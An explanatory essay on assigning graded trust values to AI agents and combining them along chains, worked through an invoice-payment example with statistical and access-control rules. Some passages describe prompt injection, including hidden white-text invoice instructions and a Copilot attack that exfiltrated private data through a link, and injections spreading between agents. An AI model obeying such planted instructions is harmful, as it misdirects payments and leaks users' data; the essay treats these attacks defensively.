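# Graded trust in AI agents and how to combine it along chains of agents

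## Why trust an AI agent by degrees?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools to search files, open web pages, run code or send messages. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe a model "repeatedly calling tools in a loop" on a person's behalf. The person states a task in ordinary language, and the model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one. Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025), in *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, define an agent more widely, as any compound system that contains at least one language model and pursues goals, usually with some autonomy, memory and tools. On that view, an agent's security depends on both its parts and the connections between them.

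In a chain of agents, each agent works on the output of the one before. Suppose a company pays its suppliers through a chain of four agents. A reader extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number from each invoice. A matcher finds the corresponding purchase order. A checker compares the invoice and the order against the company's payment rules, and a payer sends the money. The company has tested each agent separately and found that the probability of handling an invoice correctly is 0.98 for the reader, 0.95 for the matcher, 0.99 for the checker and 0.97 for the payer. These figures are illustrative, but they are enough to show most of the difficulties.

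The chain can go wrong without an attacker. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The reader might turn $1,450 into $14,500, or supply an account number for an invoice that has none. Nichols and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that no mechanism provably prevents hallucinations. A chain also makes them harder to catch. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted hallucinations at the first stage of agent pipelines that had no verification at the handoffs. The false numbers survived and turned into derived calculations, then prose, then conclusions with editorial approval, becoming harder to detect at each change. Similarly, the matcher could explain the misread invoice amount as two orders billed together, which would make the error look better supported than the wrong number alone.

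An attacker can also use prompt injection, placing instructions in content that an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker. For example, a dishonest supplier could print white text on a white invoice telling any AI system that the bank details have changed. Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 real attacks on agents, and several needed little more than text placed where the agent would read it. In one, the attacker sent a message with a hidden prompt to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. When the user asked for a summary, Copilot searched for private data, encoded it and put it in a harmless-looking link. The user clicked the link, which sent the data to the attacker.

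There is no simple way to forbid text that an agent reads from changing its behaviour, because instructions and data reach a language model in one stream (Shkolnikov, 2026, *Composable Trust for Language Models*). Agents also need to learn from some of what they read, such as tool documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful change of plan from an injection by where the new input came from and how much of the task it changes.

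Hallucinations and prompt injections can both spread from one agent to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, defines both kinds of spread in its glossary. In a cascading reliability failure, one agent accepts another's erroneous output as valid and passes the error on, "often with broader consequence at each step". In a prompt infection, malicious instructions copy themselves from agent to agent, and a compromised agent may rewrite them before passing them on.

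### Two senses of "trusted"

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if its failure breaks the security policy. The system relies on it, whether or not it deserves that. This usage misleads newcomers, because in ordinary speech a trusted colleague is someone who has earned reliance. The better word for that is "trustworthy".

Engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. They try to keep it small, since every part is one more thing that must not fail. The payer is trusted in this sense from the day somebody installs it, however bad it is at its job, because it holds the company's bank credentials. An excellent agent may need no such trust if a person reviews everything it produces before it takes effect.

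People have often confused the two ideas. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security research, note that designers long treated authorization as a stand-in for trust, expecting a user or program to behave once it had logged in. Shkolnikov lists further meanings of trust. In human–computer interaction research, it is a person's willingness to rely on a system under uncertainty, and in AI policy it is a set of audited properties such as fairness and accountability.

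A trust value is a number or an ordered grade that expresses how far one may rely on an agent, or on its output, for a stated kind of task. It describes trustworthiness, which should influence who holds the bank credentials but does not settle the question. Nichols and colleagues illustrate why the kind of task matters with an agent that has a good reputation for general queries and a poor one for financial transactions. A single overall score would hide the poor reputation, which the company's accountants need to know about.

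### What a yes-or-no label loses

Most teams have no such scale and give an agent either full access or read-only access, according to AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access leaves most of their abilities unused. AWS sells a platform for running agents, so it has an interest in promoting a middle ground, but the invoice chain supports its criticism.

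A yes-or-no label gives all four agents the same "yes", even though the matcher makes five times as many errors as the checker. A manager who can afford one human reviewer can't use these labels to assign that person to the agent that makes the most errors.

The label is also slow to reflect new evidence. If the matcher handles 500 invoices without a mistake, or the vendor replaces the underlying model, the company should change how much it relies on the matcher, but neither event is likely to change the label from "yes" to "no" or back. Shi and colleagues attribute many attacks to permissions that stay fixed while an agent's trustworthiness changes, so that an agent that has started to hallucinate, or that an attacker has captured, keeps all the access it had before. Nichols and colleagues likewise hold that trust in an agent should not be permanent and may be warranted in some circumstances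 but not in others.

How much trust an agent needs also depends on the stakes. An agent that is good enough to pay $40 for stationery may not be good enough to pay $400,000 for machinery. Shi and colleagues propose a score that multiplies the trust in the agent's picture of the world by the trust in its current plan, then divides the result by the damage the action could do. If the score is above a high threshold, the agent acts alone. If it falls between the high threshold and a low one, the system stops and asks the user, and below the low threshold it refuses. Suppose the same agent is considering three payments, with both trust figures at 0.9 and the thresholds at 2 and 1. A payment with a possible damage of 0.3 scores 2.7 and goes through. At a damage of 0.6 the score is 1.35 and a person has to confirm, and at 0.9 the score is 0.9 and the system blocks the payment.

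The ratio is easy to calculate, but its inputs are hard to get right. Trust and damage have no common unit, so the ratio can look precise but means nothing until someone has calibrated both scales against real outcomes.

### The case for keeping the label

However finely a company grades its agents, software must still either allow or block each action, such as a payment, which is why Christodorescu and colleagues call access control a "gate". A trust value is at most one input to that decision.

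A second advantage of simple labels is that people can prove things about them. Shi and colleagues argue that no general procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions. Their proof shows that such a procedure could also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, and no general procedure can do that for every program. The argument is correct, but it concerns arbitrary agents, so proofs may still be possible for a system that someone has deliberately kept narrow.

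Shkolnikov built a system that sorts every input into one of four trust levels according to the channel it arrived on. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents, and material from tools and the web. A small program outside the language model permits an action only if the inputs that control it have a high enough trust level. Because there are only four levels, Shkolnikov could go through the combinations and prove that no untrusted input can authorize an action. A separate part of the system uses the model itself to strip commands out of text from the lower levels, and Shkolnikov could only measure how well that works. It raised the share of injection attempts that the system withstood from 27% to 94%, but the figure fell to 87% when testers adapted their attacks. The proof doesn't depend on how attackers adapt, but it assumes that the operator,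 the small program and the interface that carries out actions are all uncompromised.

The labels are provable because they are few and a fixed rule assigns them, which holds for four levels as well as for two, the smallest case. In another version of the design, the system performs an action that the user requested but refuses the same action when it appears in data the user pasted in. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a similar scheme for tool calls as "simple, deterministic, and easy to audit". But everything depends on whoever assigns the labels when data enter the system. If the company marks every field of an invoice "external", the account number, which a fraudster would change, gets the same label as the date.

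These are reasons not to base the final decision on a finely graded score alone, especially one that a model produced, but they are not reasons to avoid grading. This is awkward for AI agents because in many systems a model already makes the final decision.

### A trusted base that is right 99% of the time

In an ordinary computer, the trusted computing base consists of hardware, the core of the operating system and a reference monitor, which approves or rejects each request. All of these behave predictably. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of the no-execute bit, a hardware mark on a region of memory that prevents the processor from ever running anything in that region as instructions. Other defences can rely on this guarantee. The researchers ask the reader to imagine a memory defence built on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability.

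They argue that agents put engineers in that position. A language model reads the untrusted content, chooses the action and often does the screening too, so the system's security depends on it. Yet the same prompt can produce different outputs. Training a model never to do something gives only a probabilistic guarantee, and the probability varies with the inputs and the context.

They see three consequences. A hypothetical reference monitor that denies 99% of unauthorized access attempts still lets 1% through, and attackers can look for those cases. Nobody can formally prove that the model will always enforce the policy, as engineers can for some conventional components. And because models represent text as points in a continuous space, attackers can use optimization to search for inputs that look harmless but cause a violation.

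The checker in the invoice chain is also rated 0.99. If nothing else stops a forged invoice from reaching the payer, the checker is in effect the reference monitor. A success rate measured on honest invoices is weak evidence of how well it catches forged ones.

Christodorescu and colleagues recommend correcting the model's decisions with deterministic information from outside it. Their example, SkillFence, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's misunderstandings. The company could similarly use a few lines of ordinary code to compare the account number on each invoice with the one in its supplier records. The researchers call it "perhaps impossible" to go further and build provable defences on a probabilistic base.

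This argument counts against the bare label, since a "yes" attached to a language model hides a probability, but it counts just as much against reading a trust value of 0.99 as a security guarantee. Christodorescu and colleagues ultimately want enforcement that does not depend on a probability at all. Where a deterministic check is available, the company should probably use it and keep the scores for questions that no such check can answer, such as whether the matcher found the right purchase order.

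### What the 2025 workshop proposed

*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, by Nichols and colleagues, came out of a workshop that the research funder Schmidt Sciences held with the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its recommendations on trust between agents start with identity. Before one agent can hold a score for another, it needs a reliable way to establish which agent it is dealing with. Otherwise, a bad agent could pass itself off as a good one and benefit from its reputation. Nichols and colleagues want that identity check kept separate from any particular reputation scheme, so that schemes can be added or dropped without breaking it.

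They mention several ways to define the score and do not choose between them. One is to add up the accuracy or alignment of an agent's past actions, perhaps with weights or an average over time. Another is to keep a score for each pair of agents, because two agents built on the same base may have different configurations, or one may have received a patch that made it worse. Since precise scores may be impossible to compute, they also suggest looking at approximations. They warn that anyone who uses trust scores should do so "with the understanding they will be flawed", and they advise designers to compensate with redundancy and to make the scores only one part of a system's security.

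Nichols and colleagues describe building such a mechanism as an engineering need. Elsewhere in the same document, they say that determining whether an agent is trustworthy at all is a significant open research challenge, even with full access to its code and weights. These judgements are in tension, because a company could have a working score for each agent fairly soon and still not know how reliable the score is. The advice on redundancy is also conditional, since a second checker helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses.

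### From one agent to a chain

Scores for the four agents do not yet give a score for the payment. There are two main ways to get one.

Under the weakest-link rule, called the low water mark in computer security, a result takes the lowest trust value of anything that went into it, so the payment gets the matcher's 0.95. A reliability calculation uses the failure rates of the parts to find the chance that the whole chain succeeds. In the simplest case, this means multiplying the four probabilities, which gives about 0.894.

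Shkolnikov's levels and the scheme in *Causality Laundering* both follow the weakest-link rule. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, report that people certify agent pipelines by multiplication, a method borrowed from engineering. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives the same product but requires failures to be independent, which it calls an idealization. Engineers often restate such results as a mean time between failures, and for agents it makes sense to count in tasks instead of hours. At 0.894, the company should expect a failed payment about every nine or ten invoices. Someone who mistook the 0.95 for a success rate would expect one every twenty.

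Both rules, taking the lowest value and multiplying the values, can come from a single formula. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) combines five layers of trust within one agent, including its reliability about facts, its behaviour and its adherence to its role. The formula first lowers each layer's value for weaknesses in the layers it depends on, then takes a kind of average that, at one extreme setting, is the lowest value. It follows from the formula that, at this setting, the composite is the lowest of the original values if no layer depends on any other, and their product if every layer depends fully on all those beneath it. Layers of one agent are not agents in a chain, but the same arithmetic applied to the invoice chain would put the payment between 0.894 and 0.95, depending on how heavily each agent relies on the ones before it.

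## Where could an agent's trust value come from?

The four values in the invoice chain are probabilities of success, but many systems use trust values that mean something else. Shkolnikov's four levels, for example, are a ranking, with no defined distance between them.

Other trust values are scores on an invented scale. MolTrust, a company that runs a trust registry for agents, calculates one from signed records of past interactions and marks an agent down if its endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business. A sample authorization in *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) allows a shopping agent to deal only with parties that score at least 60. A score of 60 doesn't mean that an agent succeeds 60% of the time. Kroehl, who writes for the company, describes the registry's thresholds as heuristics that remain untested under attack.

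The weakest-link rule uses only the order of the trust values, so it works with probabilities, ranks or invented scores, as long as all the agents are on the same scale. Multiplication, however, requires probabilities. Suppose one chain has two agents with registry scores of 90 and 41, and another has two agents with scores of 60 each. The products are 3,690 and 3,600, so the first chain ranks higher. If the registry lowers every score by 10 points, the agents and their order stay the same, but the products become 2,480 and 2,500, so the second chain ranks higher. The weakest-link rule ranks the second chain higher both times. Shi and colleagues' ratio is open to the same kind of reversal as the products, unless both of the trust figures it multiplies are probabilities.

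A probability also needs a stated task and a definition of success. A reader that scores 0.98 on typed invoices may do much worse on handwritten ones. The company also has to decide whether a correct amount with a wrong date counts as a success.

### Estimates from a track record

The simplest estimate is the success fraction, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If the reader got 98 of 100 test invoices right, its fraction is 0.98. But the fraction doesn't show how many attempts it is based on. An agent that got its only task right scores 1.0, higher than the reader, and an agent that hasn't attempted any tasks has no score.

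Statisticians often handle this with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the record so far. Its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. With no evidence, both are 1 and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the estimated chance of success on the next task is α/(α + β). A new agent therefore starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.67 after one success and 0.75 after two. The reader, with 98 successes and 2 failures, has α = 99 and β = 3, which gives 0.971. With 980 successes in 1,000 tasks, its estimate would be 0.979, and the standard deviation of the curve would shrink from about 0.017 to 0.005.

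A company with relevant experience can start from a trust value other than 0.5. If similar readers usually get 95% of invoices right, it might start with α = 19 and β = 1, as if the reader had already got 19 of 20 invoices right. The reader's actual score of 98 out of 100 then gives a trust value of 0.975. The starting point strongly affects a new agent's trust value but has little effect after a thousand invoices.

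When errors are expensive, the company may prefer a deliberately cautious figure. The Wilson lower bound, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, is roughly the lowest true success rate that still fits the record reasonably well:

lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In this formula, p is the success fraction, n is the number of attempts and z sets how cautious the bound is, with 1.96 giving the usual 95% interval. For 98 successes in 100, the numerator is 0.980 + 0.019 − 0.033, or about 0.966, and dividing by 1.038 gives a bound of 0.930. For 980 in 1,000, the success fraction is the same but the bound is 0.969. Ten times as many attempts reduce the gap between the success fraction and the bound from 0.050 to 0.011.

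For a perfect record, the formula simplifies to n/(n + z²). Ten successes out of ten give a bound of only 0.722, and an agent needs 381 correct invoices in a row before its bound reaches 0.99.

The choice of estimate can change which agent counts as the weakest link. Suppose the company has tested the matcher on 1,000 invoices, with 950 correct, and a newly installed payer on 30, with 29 correct. The matcher has the lower success fraction, at 0.950 against 0.967, but the payer's lower bound is much lower, at 0.833 against 0.935. The payer may well be the better agent, but the company doesn't know that yet. The lower bound is more useful if the company wants to know where more testing would help most.

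These estimates assume that future invoices resemble past ones, that one outcome doesn't affect the next, and that somebody finds out whether each attempt succeeded. The last condition is often the hardest to meet. A payment to a fraudster's account looks like a success and improves the payer's record until the real supplier complains, perhaps weeks later.

### Old evidence and unfamiliar work

An agent's record can go out of date, and it may not carry over to a different kind of work. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a program with rules for both problems, which sits between a group of agents and the memory they share. When an agent tries to write a value that contradicts the stored one, the program scores both claims. Each score is a weighted average, with equal weights by default, of how recent the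 claim is, how good its evidence is and the program's trust value for the agent that made it. The program keeps the claim with the higher score, or both claims if the scores differ by less than 0.05.

The trust part is each agent's success fraction, which the program tracks separately for each domain. An agent with no record in a domain starts at a neutral 0.5, so even an excellent coding agent gets 0.5 on its first medical task. Jlassi and colleagues want to prevent an agent's reputation in one field from overriding a specialist in another. Only outcomes judged by someone outside the system can change the value. For high-stakes decisions, the program uses the Wilson lower bound instead of the fraction.

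Separate scores leave less evidence for each one. If the company scored its reader separately for each of 20 suppliers, 100 test invoices would leave five per supplier, and even five out of five gives a lower bound of only 0.566. A Beta estimate could reduce this problem by starting each new domain near the agent's overall rate, with a small weight. Jlassi and colleagues rule out any such fallback. That seems right where a bad agent could do well on easy work to gain power over dangerous work, but for one reader and 20 similar suppliers it discards useful information.

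Trust also decays. With a half-life of 30 days, an idle agent's distance from 0.5 halves every month:

trust now = 0.5 + (last trust value − 0.5) × 2^(−days/30)

The reader's 0.98 would fall to 0.74 after 30 idle days and 0.62 after 60. The decayed value works well enough as one factor in deciding between two conflicting claims, but it is no longer a probability of success. If the whole company shut for 30 days, all four agents would drop to between 0.72 and 0.75, and the product for the chain would fall from 0.894 to about 0.29. As a probability, that would mean about seven in ten payments fail, and the closure gives no reason to expect that.

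A company that wants to multiply its trust values could reduce the weight of old evidence instead of lowering the estimate. Halving the counts after a month turns 98 successes out of 100 into 49 out of 50. The lower bound drops from 0.930 to 0.895, which reflects greater doubt, but the success fraction stays at 0.98, so the company isn't predicting worse work. Time is a crude guide to when to discount a record. A version change is probably a better one, because the old record may be useless once the vendor replaces the model.

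Jlassi and colleagues tested the program on rumours from Twitter, on questions answered from web sources, and on synthetic data in which they could vary the reliability of sources. They compared it with a simple rule under which the latest write always wins. The synthetic test tells most about trust values:

| Rule for choosing between claims | Conflicts decided | Correct when decided | Decisions that chose a wrong value over an available correct one |
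|---|---|---|---|
| Recency, evidence and trust together | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7% |
| The same, with trust fixed at 0.5 | 32.6% | 63.2% | 15.5% |
| Trust alone | 54.0% | 64.0% | 13.3% |
| Evidence alone | 83.7% | 57.7% | 24.2% |
| Latest write wins | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3% |

Learned trust values let the program decide many more conflicts than a fixed 0.5 did, and with fewer errors. But because of its caution, the full rule got far fewer cases right than the latest-write rule, 39.9% against 56.8% when every undecided case counts as an error. That may be acceptable for invoices, since a person reviews undecided cases, while a wrong decision is sent to the bank for payment.

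The evidence from real data is weaker. Accuracy on decided cases rose from 16.0% to 17.7% for the rumours and from 38.4% to 42.2% for the web questions, but both gains could be due to chance. The program also made far fewer wrong overwrites on the web questions, but trust did not cause this, because the researchers fixed it at 0.5 for every source. Decay and strict separation of domains are central to the design, but no test isolated the effect of either.

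### What a benchmark rate counts

A company with no record of its own might use a figure from a public benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. The model gets no tools or documents and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

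In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that runs the benchmark, reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined. The calculation leaves out correct answers, so a manager would be mistaken to conclude from the rate that the model is wrong more often than right and give it a trust value of 0.41.

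For example, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. So out of 1,000 questions, it gets about 790 right and 120 wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to the other 90. The same 120 errors are 12% of all questions but 57% of the 210 it did not get right.

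The hallucination rate alone doesn't determine the overall error rate. At a hallucination rate of 59%, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly is wrong on about 12% of them, and a model that answers 40% correctly is wrong on about 35%. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra just below Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy, so GPT-6.2 Astra's share of wrong answers is at least about 12%, but we can't calculate the exact share without its accuracy figure.

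For a chain of agents, the most useful error rate is usually the share of wrong answers among those an agent passes on, because the next agent may take a wrong answer as fact, but not a refusal. Between 12% and 13% of the answers Claude Fable 5.2 gave were wrong, depending on how many of the remaining 90 responses were partial answers. The hallucination rate is more useful for predicting how a model will respond to a question beyond its knowledge.

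Even a figure with the right denominator may not suit the job. An agent reading an invoice has the text in front of it, so its memory for facts matters little. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that models from three different laboratories led in different subject areas, which supports keeping separate scores for separate kinds of work. Benchmark figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October it removed questions that had become too easy from the benchmark, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. Until the company has results of its own, it might use a benchmark rate as the starting point for a Beta estimate, giving it the weight of a few imaginary invoices.

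### A model's own confidence

A model can also state how sure it is of an answer. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. There are good reasons to check calibration before relying on a model's stated confidence. OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that the usual first stage of training would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. Generating a valid answer is at least as hard as judging whether a candidate answer is valid, because the model must in effect make that judgment for each candidate. Jackson and colleagues add that most benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence in later training.

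The company can measure calibration with the same records it uses for success rates. If the reader gave 1,000 invoices a confidence of 0.99 and got 940 of them right, the company should treat a stated 0.99 as 0.94.

This is worth the trouble because confidence can vary from one invoice to the next, whereas a track record gives every invoice the same value. Suppose the reader handles 900 clean invoices with a success rate of 0.995 and 100 blurred ones with a rate of 0.845, and its stated confidence matches those rates. Its average is still 0.98, but 15 or 16 of its roughly 20 errors are in the blurred pile, so a person who reviews only those 100 invoices can catch more than three quarters of the errors. A reader that stated 0.98 for every invoice would be just as well calibrated overall but wouldn't help the reviewer decide which ones to check.

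Jlassi and colleagues' program stores an agent's stated confidence for later audits but never uses it in a decision, because an agent could win arguments by claiming to be certain. That makes sense for a memory open to many agents, some of which may be hostile. For the company's own reader, corrected confidence is probably too useful to discard.

### Provenance and consistency

Some systems attach trust to the source of a claim instead of the agent that repeats it. For example, the evidence part of Jlassi and colleagues' score gives a grade of 1.00 to input from a verified user, 0.90 to a database record, 0.85 to a tool's output, 0.75 to a document, 0.30 to an agent's bare assertion and 0.10 to anything missing a required signature. The program multiplies this grade by the relevance of the evidence. An agent can't raise its own grade, because the program assigns the grades and rejects any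 message that includes one.

The researchers chose these numbers, and nobody has shown that documents are right 75% of the time, so the numbers are ranks rather than measured probabilities. Sources of the same type also get the same number whatever their quality, so a forged invoice and a genuine one would both get 0.75. Provenance is most useful for catching claims that have no source, such as an account number that appears in the matcher's output but in no invoice or supplier record.

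Consistency is weaker evidence. The company could run the reader five times on each invoice and trust the result more when all five readings agree. Disagreement is a good warning sign, but the readings may agree only because the same model misread the same smudge five times. Shared memory carries a similar risk, since agents can start to treat a claim as an established fact if they repeat it often enough. Jlassi and colleagues' program therefore tracks how often each entry changes and freezes it when agents keep switching it back and forth.

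### Trust at second hand

Sometimes the company has no record of an agent and must rely on somebody else's. Audun Jøsang developed subjective logic, a probability calculus that represents ignorance explicitly, partly for this purpose. It expresses an opinion as three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the agent will perform, disbelief, and uncertainty. An agent with no record gets 0, 0 and 1. With a record of *s* successes and *f* failures, belief is *s*/(*s* + *f* + 2), disbelief is *f*/(*s* + *f* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*s* + *f* + 2). Multiplying the uncertainty by a base rate and adding the result to the belief gives a single probability, which equals the Beta estimate when the base rate is 0.5.

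Suppose a partner firm recommends a new matcher after trying it on 38 invoices, of which it got 36 right and 2 wrong. The partner's opinion of the matcher is 0.90 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.05 uncertainty. The company has followed eight of this partner's recommendations before, and all eight turned out well, so its opinion of the partner as a recommender is 0.80 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.20 uncertainty.

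Subjective logic discounts the partner's opinion of the matcher by the company's belief in the partner. The company's belief in the matcher is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, its disbelief is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the remaining 0.24 is uncertainty. At a base rate of 0.5, the partner would estimate the matcher's success rate at 0.925 and the company would estimate it at 0.84. If the opinion had passed through one more firm with the same record as the partner, the company's belief would be 0.576 and its uncertainty 0.392.

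The rule sensibly turns doubt about the recommender into uncertainty about the matcher, never into disbelief. If the partner had a terrible record, with a belief of only 0.10, the company's uncertainty about the matcher would be 0.905, almost as high as before it asked. Plain multiplication loses this distinction, so a product of 0.72 could mean either that the matcher often fails or that the company knows little about it. The base rate matters a lot, though, when the company turns the opinion back into one number. If most matchers on the market succeed 95% of the time, a base rate of 0.95 raises the company's estimate from 0.84 to about 0.95, and the discount almost disappears.

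Recommendations may also arrive by several routes. If two partners rely on the same tester, their recommendations are one piece of evidence, and counting it twice would exaggerate its weight. *Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, by Jøsang, Pope and Hayward, derives trust between two parties from the paths that connect them. It simplifies a complex network by removing the most uncertain paths, which can discard information. *Optimal Trust Network Analysis with Subjective Logic*, by Jøsang and Bhuiyan, avoids that loss by splitting links instead.

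### Is trust transitive?

All of this assumes that trust can pass from one party to another. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, object to the common assumption that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C. They worry about cases in which B can add to A's trust assumptions without A's agreement. Suppose the company trusts its matcher, and the matcher's developer then connects it to another firm's agent for looking up suppliers. The company now depends on an agent it has never tested and may not have heard of.

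*Living in an impossible world* (Christianson, 2013) goes further and argues that the less users have to trust, the better. In the analysis of security protocols, trust is usually a substitute for certain knowledge, and there is nothing to trust where no risk remains. On this view, trust that spreads involuntarily is corrosive, because people lose control over the risks they run and may not know about them.

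Columbia University's *Transitive Trust*, a lecture slide on computer security, states instead that A does trust C, often without knowing it. Its example is single sign-on, in which many services accept one login. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the slide uses "trust" as security engineers do, to mean reliance, and reliance does pass along a chain. If the lookup agent fails, the company's payments fail, whatever the company believes. Good reason for confidence does not pass along the chain, because the matcher's sound record is no evidence about an agent that somebody attached to it later.

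Researchers who build trust networks reply by separating trust in an agent's work from trust in its recommendations. A good mechanic may be a poor judge of other mechanics. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope point out in *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation* that passing trust from Alice through Bob to Claire assumes that Bob recommends Claire to Alice. Alice then needs a view of how well Bob judges people like Claire, and his recommendation has to concern the work Alice wants done. In the invoice chain, the checker's 0.99 is for comparing invoices with payment rules, so it would be wrong to use it to discount the checker's opinion of a new payer.

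The reply answers the objection when someone makes a recommendation and someone else decides whether to accept it. It doesn't cover the hidden lookup agent, which nobody recommended. It also requires evidence that companies rarely have much of, because they follow recommendations far less often than they process invoices. Even the partner's record of eight out of eight has a Wilson lower bound of only 0.68.

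The invoice chain also isn't a chain of recommendations, because the reader gives the matcher an amount without vouching for the matcher's work. If the amount is wrong, the payment will be wrong too. A bad recommender, by contrast, may still have named a good agent, so subjective logic counts a recommender's failures as uncertainty. If every payment needs both the reader and the matcher to be right, and their errors are unrelated, the figure should be 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.931. Applying the recommendation rule instead, with 0.98 and 0.95 treated as exact and a base rate of 0.5, would wrongly give 0.941, because half of the reader's errors would count as successes.

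## How does the weakest-link rule work in a chain of agents?

Security engineers had a rule for trust in passed-on data long before language models existed. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, who worked on secure military computers at the MITRE Corporation, argued that secrecy levels do not protect data from sabotage. One of his examples was a database of transport routes. Many unimportant programs need to read it, so it can't be secret, but emergency logistics depend on it, so few programs should be able to change it. Biba therefore gave every running program and every file an integrity label, which records how far one can trust its source not to have corrupted it.

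Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program's level can fall each time it reads something:

new level of the program = min(old level of the program, level of what it read)

A program may write only to files at or below its current level, and it may call only programs at or below that level. After it reads a file, its level is no higher than the file's. So if data pass from a file to a program, then to another file, and so on, the last file can't have a higher level than the first, however long the chain is.

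Biba's strict integrity policy, which is better known today, forbids the read instead. A program's level never changes, and the program can't open anything below that level. It can keep running after a refused read, but many files are out of its reach. Under the low-water mark, a program can read anything, but a single read of a low-level file can leave it unable to do its job, and Biba saw no remedy except to restart it. FreeBSD includes a version of the low-water mark called LOMAC (Low Water-Mark Mandatory Access Control), and there has been a project to add one to Linux.

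A strict ban on reading untrusted data would severely limit AI agents, because reading outside material is a large part of their work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) instead applies the low-water mark rule, under which a model's privilege drops to that of the data's source whenever the model reads untrusted data.

### The rule on the invoice chain

The rule is easy to follow with only two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted". A supplier logs in to the company's portal and uploads an invoice, which the company labels trusted. The reader is trusted and has read only trusted data, so the amount it extracts is trusted. The matcher adds a trusted purchase order, and its output is trusted for the same reason, as are the outputs of the checker and the payer. The bank tool accepts only trusted requests, so the payment goes through.

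The next invoice arrives as an attachment from an unknown address, and the company labels it untrusted. When the reader opens it, the reader becomes untrusted, along with everything it then writes. The matcher becomes untrusted when it reads the reader's output, followed by the checker and then the payer, so the bank tool refuses the payment. The purchase order was genuine and the checker found nothing wrong, but neither fact can raise the payer's label. Under the strict policy, the reader couldn't have opened the attachment.

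The four trust values work the same way. Each agent starts at its own value, because an agent can spoil good data by itself. Purdue University's lecture slides *Access Control* note that a program can introduce bad data without reading any, whereas it can't leak a secret it hasn't read. In the table, the invoice and the purchase order have labels high enough not to affect the result. In the last column, the reader has also opened an email that the company labels 0.2.

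| Agent | Starting value | Value after reading, normal invoice | Value after reading, with the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| Matcher | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Checker | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Payer | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

If the company requires at least 0.9 for a payment, the normal invoice passes and the other one stops. The result would be the same if the matcher rather than the reader had opened the email, except that the reader would have kept its 0.98. If the payer had opened the email just after sending the money, that payment would have kept its 0.95 and the next one would have scored 0.2.

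The 0.2 means only that the company has decided to rely on email from strangers less than on any of its agents, and 0.3 would have worked just as well. Like a registry score, it is not a success rate. Any result calculated with such a number is a grade, even though the agents' own values came from tests.

### The properties of a minimum

A minimum doesn't depend on the order or grouping of its inputs. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that collects labelled data as it works. The final label is the starting label combined with the labels of everything the agent took in, so the system can store just the current label rather than the whole history. The paper also proves that the label never rises and that, with a finite number of grades, it eventually stops falling. With five grades, for example, it can fall at most four times.

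Repeating a value also leaves the result unchanged, since the minimum of 0.95 and 0.95 is 0.95. So a second recommendation that relies on the same tester as the first has no effect.

The rule uses only the ranking of the grades, as the registry scores showed, so it suits grades that are not probabilities, such as Shkolnikov's four levels. It is also the least pessimistic rule that never ranks a result above any of its inputs, since the minimum is the highest value such a result can have.

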